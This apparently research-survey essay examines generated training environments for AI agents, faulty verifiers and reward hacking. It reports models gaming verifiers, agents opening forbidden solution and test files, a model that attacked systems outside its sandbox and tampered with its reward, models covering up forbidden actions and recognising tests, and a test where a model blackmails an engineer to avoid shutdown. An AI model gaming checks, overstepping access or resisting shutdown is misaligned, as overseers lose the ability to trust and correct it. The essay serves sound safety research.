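Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to create data that makes every task possible, and to put all the necessary information in the task itself. For deletion tasks, they asked for "expendable records that can be safely deleted". The agent is always logged in as user 1, who owns most of the data.

Each of these instructions helps produce working environments, but together they remove the situations in which an agent should stop, ask a question or refuse. An agent that deletes whatever it is told to delete loses no reward, just as a model trained only on solvable math problems loses nothing by always answering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they omitted refusals and that their agents get no training in access control. On BFCLv3's hallucination test, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, although the other two sizes barely changed. They attribute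 the weakness to their format rule, which encourages tool calls and penalizes refusals.

#### Difficulty

The tasks had no target difficulty. About 35% needed three tool calls or fewer, and 18% needed at least eleven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of the tasks. Each of the three Qwen3 models never solved roughly a quarter of its training tasks, so it had no successful attempts at those tasks to learn from.

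An author can make some of these choices explicit by requiring the language model to write them as function arguments. GPT-4o had to write every obstacle course as a function of difficulty, so the training code could vary the difficulty. For the shooting game, the author could likewise require an argument for the number of targets, with a range.

### How repetitive are the generated sets?

Li and colleagues' survey finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether generated environments are correct, but have studied diversity, complexity and realism much less. Existing measures of diversity mostly compare text or code.

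Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into a point on a plane, divided the plane into cells and counted how many cells the tasks occupied. Their full system filled significantly more cells than versions without the archive or without the filter for interesting tasks. They trained no agents in this test, so it measures the variety of the proposed tasks rather than what an agent could learn from them.

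Wang and colleagues discarded new scenarios that were too similar to earlier ones and capped the most common categories. In the finished environments, they found no function that closely duplicated one in another environment and almost no overlap in tool names. The average distance between environments was about the same whether GPT-5, Claude or an open Qwen model wrote them. They conclude that the diversity comes from the pipeline's design, not the particular model.

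A random sample of 100 scenario names looks more repetitive. Twelve of the names include the word "Hub". There are two marketplaces for virtual goods, two payment services for merchants and three schedulers or networks for volunteers. At least six are businesses for pet owners, probably because "Pet Services" was one of a few dozen categories that the prompt asked GPT-5 to cover. The proportions come from that list, and a company that wanted an assistant for office work would presumably choose different proportions.

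Measures of text and code also can't detect patterns that all the environments share. A pet shop and a payment service can share no code, yet both teach an agent that every request is possible and every deletion is safe. To find such patterns, an author has to compare behaviors, as with the coin and the right-hand wall. Wang and colleagues' prompt does this for searches by requiring both matching and non-matching records, so an agent that returns everything should fail. For deletions, one could count the tasks in which following the instruction literally would remove something the user needs.

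## Faults in generated environments and how they are checked

A generated environment includes its own verifier code, which computes the reward and can be wrong. If the verifier is faulty, an agent can earn full reward for the wrong behavior, and training reinforces that behavior. This differs from the CoinRun and cheese experiments, where the reward was correct but agents followed misleading cues.

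In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in a controlled experiment. They gave language models puzzles in which some trains go east and others west, and asked for the rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". One verifier checked only whether the answer labeled each train correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, so that a real rule would still pass but a list would not.

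They then trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. With the lenient verifier, the model's score on the lenient check began to exceed its score on the strict one midway through training, and the gap kept growing. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The renamed puzzle serves as a distinguishing level because listing and reasoning earn different rewards on it.

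A verifier's faults matter more when the agent is weak. If an agent answers correctly with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With $f = 0.1$, an agent that is right 80% of the time gets about 2% of its rewards for wrong answers, and one that is right 5% of the time gets 66%. Models also seem to take more shortcuts on hard tasks. The models that Helff and colleagues tested took 40 shortcuts in total on the ten easier levels of difficulty and 458 on the ten harder ones.

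### Kinds of fault

The music-service task described earlier, adding a song to the playlist "Driving Vibes", can illustrate five kinds of fault:

- The verifier accepts a wrong result, such as a run that adds the song but deletes another playlist.
- The verifier rejects a right result, perhaps because it expects a slightly different spelling of the title.
- The task is unsolvable, for instance because the database has no such playlist.
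- The task is a near-duplicate of fifty others that differ only in the names of the song and playlist.
- The environment doesn't resemble its real counterpart. Every search might return exactly one song, while a real catalog has covers and remixes.

An unsolvable task may look harmless, since nobody can earn a reward for solving it. It becomes harmful if the verifier also accepts something wrong. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. As Li and colleagues give the formula, leaving out a tiny constant, the weight on attempt $i$ is

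$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, it gets 3.9. In an impossible task, that one success has to be an exploit, meaning a way to get the reward without doing the task, and training pushes hard toward it.

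### An audit of terminal tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines how common faulty verifiers are in 1,860 tasks from five collections for agents that type commands into a computer. The researchers told three leading models, which could not read the verifier, to look for ways to pass each task without solving it. Another language model then reviewed every run that passed and discarded the honest solutions.

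The reviewer confirmed exploits in 409 environments, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test, it confirmed them in 47 of 89. Many of the faulty verifiers checked for outward signs of the work rather than its effect. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits, so fixing one left others open.

People checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit and found no false alarms. If those 49 are typical, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%. The check also couldn't catch exploits that the reviewer had mistaken for honest work. Because the models were told to cheat, the 22% measures the share of verifiers that can be exploited, not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them.

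### An audit of code repairs

Code-repair tasks usually come with a correct patch, which allows a stricter check. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. An attacking model proposed patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan discarded passing patches that matched the correct one line by line, then ran each remaining passing patch and the correct patch on the same inputs. A task counted as faulty if any of these patches behaved differently from the correct one.

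| Attacking model | Faulty tasks | Faulty tasks, counting only inputs the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown part of the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The result depends heavily on the attacker, so a single percentage for a benchmark means little unless the attacker is named. The comparison may also miss differences, because a language model chose the inputs, or count a valid alternative fix as wrong because it behaves differently. The figures in the last column are safer to rely on.

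The first version of the audit, from June, put the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 at 28.6%. The line-by-line comparison added later showed that three of the model's 14 tasks counted as faulty passed only with the correct fix.

Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it, so adding them would have made the verifier reject correct answers. Using a model as a judge was little help. Execution could settle 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, and only 31 of those were right. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired when only one was.

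#### Wrong fixes in real training data

Rajan estimated how often training rewards wrong work when nobody asks the model to cheat, which attack rates don't show. The 873 runs examined came from a published set used to train a coding model, and each was included because its patch had passed the tests. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the correct one on a case the task describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and combining its verdicts with those of a second model gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labeled any of these cases. In a newer set from NVIDIA, the figure was 2.3%.

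Verifiers that reject right answers have had less attention here, but they may be just as common among difficult tasks. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the verifiers for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions.

### How much harm do the faults do?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze on changes to the environments used to train its Claude models. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

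Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with exploitable rewards. In simulated tests, the model attacked systems outside its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several public Claude models. Anthropic concludes that environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. But every environment in this experiment was flawed, so the results don't show the effect of a 10% share of flawed environments.

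Other evidence is more mixed. In a later assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic found no single root cause for one model's tendency to explain away evidence that its targets were real. The tendency did not increase over the training runs examined. Rajan also cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems, in which leaky tests changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. However, that score measures coding skill, and a model that codes well may still be willing to cheat.

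### Running known answers

The simplest check is to run a correct solution and confirm that it gets the reward. This catches broken tasks and many verifiers that reject right answers, and it takes only one run per task once a solution exists. It caught all 65 of Rajan's bad tests. But most tasks have more than one correct solution, and a verifier that accepts one may reject another. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a revised verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new, equally valid one. If a language model wrote the task, the solution and the verifier, all three may also reflect the same misunderstanding.

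Running known wrong answers through a verifier tests whether it rejects them. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 science tasks, spoiled them in 780 simple ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the real verifiers on the results. Five verifiers wrongly accepted at least one spoiled output. One-shot attacks by a language model had found none of these five faults, and a more persistent attacking agent had failed on the four it finished. Spoiling outputs requires no language model, but it tests only for the kinds of error somebody thought to introduce.

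People can also check a verifier by labeling real runs and comparing the labels with its decisions. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for 450 runs in a simulated smartphone. When a language model alone judged the runs, only 53% of those it accepted were true successes. For the paper's own verifier, the figure was 99%, and it accepted 95% of the true successes. This verifier compares every action that changes the phone's data with a list of required actions, so it should reject a run that also deletes an unrelated playlist. However, people had to write and cross-check that list for each scenario.

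### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see where it breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers before training starts. A script alters answers in set ways, for example by giving contradictory results or leaving out a required field. It then compares the verifier's decisions with those of a stricter version. Any answer that the verifier accepts and the stricter version rejects points to a possible fault.

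Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong math answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. Simple trial and error found an exploit in the math verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. Ray also trained a very small learner against the math verifier. The learner, which only chooses among fixed answer templates, ended with an average reward of 0.97, although only 17% of its answers were correct.

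Ray planted these faults and trained no neural network. The test of existing software is more informative about real verifiers. A widely available math checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was not properly marked as the final answer. Some designers might consider it acceptable to pass such answers. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers and still accepted all 40 right ones.

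A third tool, for checking tool calls, couldn't parse any of the 80 wrong inputs, so its perfect rejection rate was misleading. Fuzzing results therefore need to include how many inputs the verifier could read. The method needs little computing power, since all of Ray's experiments ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU. However, it can only find faults that the altered answers happen to trigger.

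### Planting faults on purpose

A hack-verifiable environment measures how readily an agent exploits a fault, while the checks above are for finding faults. The designer plants a known fault and adds code that records each time an agent uses it, so nobody has to judge the run afterward.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text-based games. Across 12 models, the average exploitation rate was 17%, and it generally rose with game difficulty. Forbidding exploitation reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a word game, a model that had exploited the fault once almost always did so again in later rounds.

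*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) set up a more realistic test by placing each task's solution and tests in a folder that agents were not supposed to explore. GPT-5.6-Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks when the prompt contained no warning, in 15.9% when it contained a general warning against shortcuts, and in none when the model was told not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when explicitly told not to read the folder.

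The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500. Every recorded access happened, but the method misses any exploit that the designers didn't plant, so the rates are lower bounds. An access doesn't reveal the agent's intent. For example, in one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the task without them.

### Hardening by a weaker model

Zeng and colleagues automated the repair of verifiers with a model weaker than the agents it defends against. They first moved each verifier into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's outputs. Then they repeated the following cycle up to 15 times:

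1. The weaker model reads the verifier and looks for an exploit.
2. If it finds one, a fixer proposes a change to the verifier or to the list of outputs it receives.
3. A reviewer checks that the change doesn't alter the task, and stored correct solutions must still pass.
4. A fresh agent solves the task from the instructions alone, to show that honest work can still succeed.

They tested the results with stronger models. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5, before and after the whole process:

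| Tasks | Attacks without sight of the verifier | Attacks after reading the verifier | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| SETA, automatically generated terminal tasks | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics chips | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |

Attacks made without seeing the verifier are closer to ordinary training, where the agent sees only its reward. But training can give an agent many more attempts than the three per task in this test, so the success rates for attacks made after reading the verifier are a useful warning. In each of the three collections, more than half of the attacks made after reading the verifier still succeeded.

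Each cycle takes several model runs, and later cycles help less. On Terminal Bench, a model that had read the verifier succeeded in 96.1% of its attacks after separation, 76.8% after two cycles and 63.1% after fifteen. Skipping steps 3 and 4 lowered this rate further, to 57.5%, but the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2%, so some of the extra security came from verifiers that rejected good work.

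The process also covered only tasks that the weaker model could already solve. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on hardened environments produces better-behaved agents.

### Diversity, complexity and fidelity

All these checks examine one environment at a time. Li and colleagues found that measures of a collection's diversity, complexity (whether tasks have a suitable difficulty) and fidelity (whether they resemble real use) are less developed than checks of correctness. Training maximizes reward averaged over the whole collection, so a set of individually correct environments can still specify the wrong task.

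Near-duplicate tasks can let an agent pass training when it would otherwise fail, even if every added task has a perfect verifier. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and training tolerates an average loss of up to 1%. An agent that never refuses but does every other task correctly has an average loss of 2% and fails. If a generator then adds 3,000 near-copies of the ordinary tasks, the same agent's average loss falls to 0.5% and it passes.

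Measures of diversity can miss this because they mostly count surface differences. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) compares the tools offered by 200 generated online shops. The average distance between two shops was 0.976, where 1 means no tools in common. But all 200 are shops, and the measure doesn't show whether any contains a request that the agent should refuse.

In the 1,000-environment set that included the music service, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed 69% of the tasks in the hardest group. Those tasks may be demanding, but they may also be impossible or wrongly graded, so the failure rate alone is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

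*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) measures fidelity by comparing the number of steps a model needs in real apps and in generated copies. The counts were similar, averaging about 5.6, after runs longer than 20 steps were excluded. Real apps sometimes took longer because of pop-ups and loading screens. The difference in step counts is small, but an agent that has never encountered a pop-up may not know how to close one.

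Researchers can compare a generated environment with a real system only when one is available. Otherwise, they can measure how well the output matches the prompt, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026). However, an environment can match its prompt perfectly and still lack necessary features that the prompt omitted.

Correctness checks can also remove requests that an agent should refuse. A pipeline that keeps only tasks some model has solved discards impossible tasks, which removes a source of exploits. But to train the agent to report impossible requests, an author has to add some back, with a verifier that rewards the agent for reporting them, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable math problems.

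## Whether broader training can replace a precise reward

Writing a correct reward for every situation is hard, and checking verifiers one at a time is slow. Adding more kinds of situations looks cheaper, so a designer might hope that enough variety will make up for an imprecise reward. That hope combines two claims:

- The weak claim is that if the reward is correct, broader training settles which goal an agent learns.
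- The strong claim is that even if the reward is only roughly right, enough variety still produces the behavior the designer intended.

CoinRun's reward was correct and only the range of coin positions was too narrow, so it tests the weak claim. Lavaland tests the strong claim because Alice's reward left out lava.

### Scores rise with the number of environments

The best evidence for breadth comes from training language models to reason. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 small environments by hand. Each has a question template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a verifier. In one environment the model sorts a list, and in another it completes a Sudoku grid. A third picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the verifier never has to integrate anything.

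They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the training set-up stayed the same. All four models became more accurate on the 50 unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. Because a single environment can generate endless problems, the gain came from having more kinds of problems rather than more data.

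Training on all 400 also helped a model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Its average score on six outside tests of math, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing to train on the original problems raised it by only 0.49 points, though it used more than three times as much computing power.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held the number of training problems at 20,000 and varied only how many environments they came from. One model trained entirely on writing functions to match given inputs and outputs. For another, this task made up a quarter of the problems, and the rest came from three other tasks: predicting a function's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The second model did better on math problems,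 which neither had trained on. On coding problems, it was slightly less likely to be right on the first attempt but more likely to be right at least once in ten attempts.

In a position paper, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that agents need practice under many different sets of rules, not just more tasks under the same rules. Leaving out the part that describes how the agent learns on the job, their objective is

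$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim p(E)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,Y(\tau;E)\,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of one attempt in environment $E$, and $Y$ is the score that the environment returns. The objective takes every score as given, so if an environment rewards the wrong behavior, an agent that learns that behavior counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether rewards are reliable across repeated trials, but a verifier that accepts the same wrong answer every time would pass that check.

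The two experiments measured capability, such as how accurately a model sorts unfamiliar lists. None of the tests included a situation where two possible goals called for different behavior, so an agent with the wrong goal could do well on them, as it could on CoinRun's original test.

### Which features have to vary

Even when the reward is correct, varying the training levels helps only if it changes the feature that distinguishes the intended goal from others the agent could learn. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels discouraged agents from running right more than varying the scenery in all of them did. Training for minimax regret can work with an even smaller share of levels that distinguish the goals.

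Making the environments very different from one another is no guarantee either. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between two environments by letting a set of test policies loose in both:

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi}\, D\big(P(z\mid\pi,E),\; P(z\mid\pi,E')\big)$$

Here $z$ is the sequence of observations, actions and feedback, and $D$ is a distance between probability distributions. The formula gives the largest difference that any of the policies would encounter. This is a sensible way to spot environments that differ only in their code. But two CoinRun levels with different scenery and physics are far apart by this measure, even if the coin is at the right-hand end of both.

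A designer who doesn't know which proxy goal to worry about has to guess what to vary. If a level has 50 features that could vary and the designer randomly picks 10 to program, each feature has a 20% chance of being included.

Some goals can be told apart only in levels where two features both take unusual values. For example, a car might learn to yield to pedestrians "at crossings or in daylight" instead of everywhere, and the difference shows only when a pedestrian is away from a crossing at night. If the designer picks features to vary at random, the chance of picking both is about 4%. Even then, if each unusual value independently appears in a tenth of the levels, only one level in a hundred can distinguish the two goals. Choosing features through a careful audit works better than choosing at random, but a person is then still specifying the task, through the generator instead of the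 reward.

New levels also need correct rewards. CoinRun's levels need no extra reward design, because the rule "+1 for the coin" applies wherever the coin is. In a set like RLVE, each new environment needs its own verifier. If each verifier independently has a 2% chance of being faulty, the probability that all of them are sound is 72% for a set of 16 and 0.6% for a set of 256. The audit of terminal tasks described earlier found exploitable verifiers in 22% of environments, so 2% may be optimistic.

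Zeng, Ivison and colleagues wrote their 400 environments themselves after trying to have leading language models do it. The models' questions were sometimes ambiguous, their generators had trouble producing valid and varied problems, and their verifiers could not handle the range of answers a model might give. Broad training still required this team to specify every task, with a generator and a verifier for each of the 400 environments.

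Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the field needs better environments more than additional ones. They agree that experts can often produce good environments fastest, and present generated environments as a complement to expert design.

### What variety does to a flawed reward

If an agent can tell levels apart and the verifier in one level gives a higher reward for an exploit than for the intended task, the best policy uses the exploit in that level, no matter how many correctly rewarded levels are added to training. Broader training can therefore replace a precise reward only for agents that don't reach the best policy or can't tell the levels apart.

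Broader training might be able to replace a precise reward because real agents don't maximize reward perfectly. An agent may learn to do the intended task in levels where the reward is correct, then keep doing it in levels where the reward is flawed, because learning to behave differently there takes extra practice. But longer or better training could remove this protection, since it depends on the agent not having learned to exploit the flaws.

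Varied training can also favor the exploit. Suppose an agent divides its training attempts evenly among several kinds of repair job, such as fixing broken spreadsheets, web pages and databases. The verifier is supposed to check that the fault is gone, but it only checks that the error log is empty, so the agent can pass by either fixing the fault or erasing the log. Each kind of job requires its own repair skill, which takes 100 attempts to learn. The agent needs 200 attempts to discover that it can erase the log, but the trick then works in every kind of job.

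| | 1 kind of job | 12 kinds of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn all the repairs | 100 | 1,200 |
| Attempts needed to learn to erase the log | 200 | 200 |
| What the agent learns first | The repair | Erasing the log |
| Score on a new kind of job | 0% | 100% |
| New jobs actually repaired | 0% | 0% |

With one kind of job, the agent learns the repair first and earns full reward, so it gains little by looking for a trick. With twelve, it learns to erase the log after only about 17 attempts at each kind of job, and then gains little by learning any repairs. A plot of the score on new jobs against the number of training environments would rise from 0% to 100%. As in domain randomization, the policy comes to rely on what stays constant across environments, which here is the flaw in the reward.

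An adaptive curriculum could make this worse. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues raise an environment's difficulty whenever the model gets 90% of that environment's hardest problems right. An exploit that always works would keep passing that threshold. Honest success would become rarer as the problems got harder, but the rising difficulty would look like progress.

The numbers in the repair example are invented, and the outcome depends on the jobs sharing one flaw. If each verifier had a different flaw, the agent would have to learn twelve separate tricks at 200 attempts each, and the repairs would come first. The strong claim is therefore most plausible when the rewards have unrelated errors. It is less plausible for environments that one language model wrote from one prompt, since they are likely to repeat the same oversights.

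Mixing sound and flawed verifiers also gives some protection. Suppose a sound verifier rejects any run with an erased log, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. Erasing the log then has an average return equal to the share of flawed verifiers, and attempting a repair has an average return equal to the agent's success rate. If 10% of verifiers are flawed, erasing the log has the higher return only if the agent succeeds at fewer than 10% of repairs. Once the agent can tell the verifiers apart, it gets the highest return by attempting repairs under sound verifiers and erasing the log under flawed ones.

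### When the new levels have no reward

Sometimes a designer can produce distinguishing levels, or record situations from deployment, but can't supply a reward for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to use such levels anyway. They trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin at the right-hand end. Their algorithm, called ACE, then did the following:

1. It collected images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward there.
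2. It compared these with images from training, where it knew which situations had earned reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin.
3. It could show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person picked the one that showed the real goal.
4. The agent trained further in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

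The researchers also tried a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

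The first row is the baseline for coins collected by accident. Standard training beat it by only 3.6 points, and ACE with one human choice by 16.2. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the scores don't show whether it lacked the skill to reach them. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it produces its candidates, so other researchers can't easily check whether it would find the right pair in a less familiar game.

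Averaging worked here because the agent could collect the coin and then run on to the end. If it had time for only one of the two, the average would give it little guidance, and someone would have to choose between them.

One question was enough to identify the right goal because there were only two candidates. With eight, a person would have to answer at least three such questions. The right goal also has to be among the candidates, and the images have to show how they differ.

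Designers can train an agent to ask for help, but only if asking increases its reward in some training levels. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 0.05 and a wrong guess reduces it by 1. Asking then increases the expected reward only where the agent would guess wrong more than one time in twenty. If the coin is always on the right, the agent never guesses wrong, so training removes the habit of asking.

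Another option is to state the goal in words. Adding the sentence "collect the coin" to every CoinRun level would change nothing by itself, because an agent can ignore a sentence that never varies. MiniGrid's missions and XLand's goals differ from level to level, which gives the agent a reason to read them. Language models have already learned from text what many words mean, so a stated goal may influence them even in situations where no reward has ever applied.

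### Broadening the alignment training of language models

Developers train language models to be honest and harmless mostly on ordinary requests, then give them jobs with more freedom and higher stakes. Some alignment researchers therefore want to broaden the training to include decisions such as whether to evade human control or how to use an unexpected opportunity for power. They would vary the setting, length and details of these scenarios. They hope that a model trained directly on such decisions wouldn't have to extrapolate from ordinary requests.

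Critics have raised several objections:

- Nobody has a list of the features that matter. "Be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" earn the same reward if someone can always check, and a model can represent either one.
- Someone has to produce the right answer for each new situation. If a process can do that reliably, why not let it make the decisions itself? Supporters answer that it may be too slow to run every time, and that training can build its conclusions into the model. But if the process produces only bland, obvious answers, the model will learn those.
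- The added lessons may conflict with the rest of training. A model that spent most of its training learning to win at any cost, followed by a short course in restraint, might later reason its way out of the restraint.
- Once a kind of decision is in the training set, developers need a different kind to test on, and good ones are scarce.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on these questions. The researchers started from tests in which Anthropic's models had misbehaved, such as a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example responses and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests. Before this training, the rate was 22%.

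| Added training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Similar temptations, keeping only responses that resist | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

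The advice examples were ordinary conversations in which the user had a dilemma and the model only discussed it, whereas in the tests the model had to act. Yet training on this small set worked as well on the tests as training on a set 28 times as large that closely resembled them, and it did better on a separate, automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior. Training on temptations similar to those in the tests didn't reduce misbehavior on that audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it improves the test score without much improving the model.

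The quality of the responses contributed more to this result than the breadth of the situations. In the last step of making the advice examples, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without that step, misbehavior was 19% instead of 1%. Responses to the similar temptations also varied widely in their effect, although the model resisted in all of them. In this kind of training the model imitates the responses, so they guide its behavior as a reward does in reinforcement learning. Specifying them carelessly therefore made the result worse even when the situations stayed the same.

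Another of their experiments supports the weak claim more directly. Nearly all the environments that taught Claude 4 models to be harmless were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to some of these environments and varied the background instructions more, but kept the users' requests the same. Although the tools were never useful for the requests, reinforcement learning on the mixture reduced misbehavior in the tests faster than training on the plain chats did. The gain was small, but it came from varying a feature that separates chat from work with tools.

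The researchers think the original misbehavior arose because safety training left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the examples resembled the test, so the result is some evidence that describing a goal in language can influence behavior where no reward applied.

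None of this tests the strong claim that broader training can replace a precise reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it, and they still see a need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

Lindsey (2026) writes in a later Anthropic report, *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The poor generalization fits the finding that training on cases similar to the test fixes little other behavior, but Lindsey's account of alignment training as a whole is less hopeful.

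In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods generalized to a held-out benchmark, longer conversations and larger models. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out narrower fixes. But all ten were problems that people had already identified and could measure.

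### Situations that nobody can stage

Some of the most important levels can't safely be included in any training set. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could actually succeed at acting against its developers. Training on a real one would mean taking the risk that the training is meant to prevent. Developers can stage imitations, but an AI that behaves well only in staged situations would earn the same reward as one that always behaves well, no matter how many staged situations are added.

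Models can notice that they are being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. It was also one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on temptations like those in the blackmail test. That training may have helped it recognize such tests, although neither the talk nor Kutasov and colleagues' results establish this.

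A staged situation can still separate the two goals if the model classifies it as real. If a model classifies 5% of staged situations as real, those situations work as distinguishing levels, and misbehaving in them lowers its reward. Making staged situations more convincing can therefore help more than adding more of them. But as models get better at detecting tests, this share shrinks, even if developers keep adding situations.
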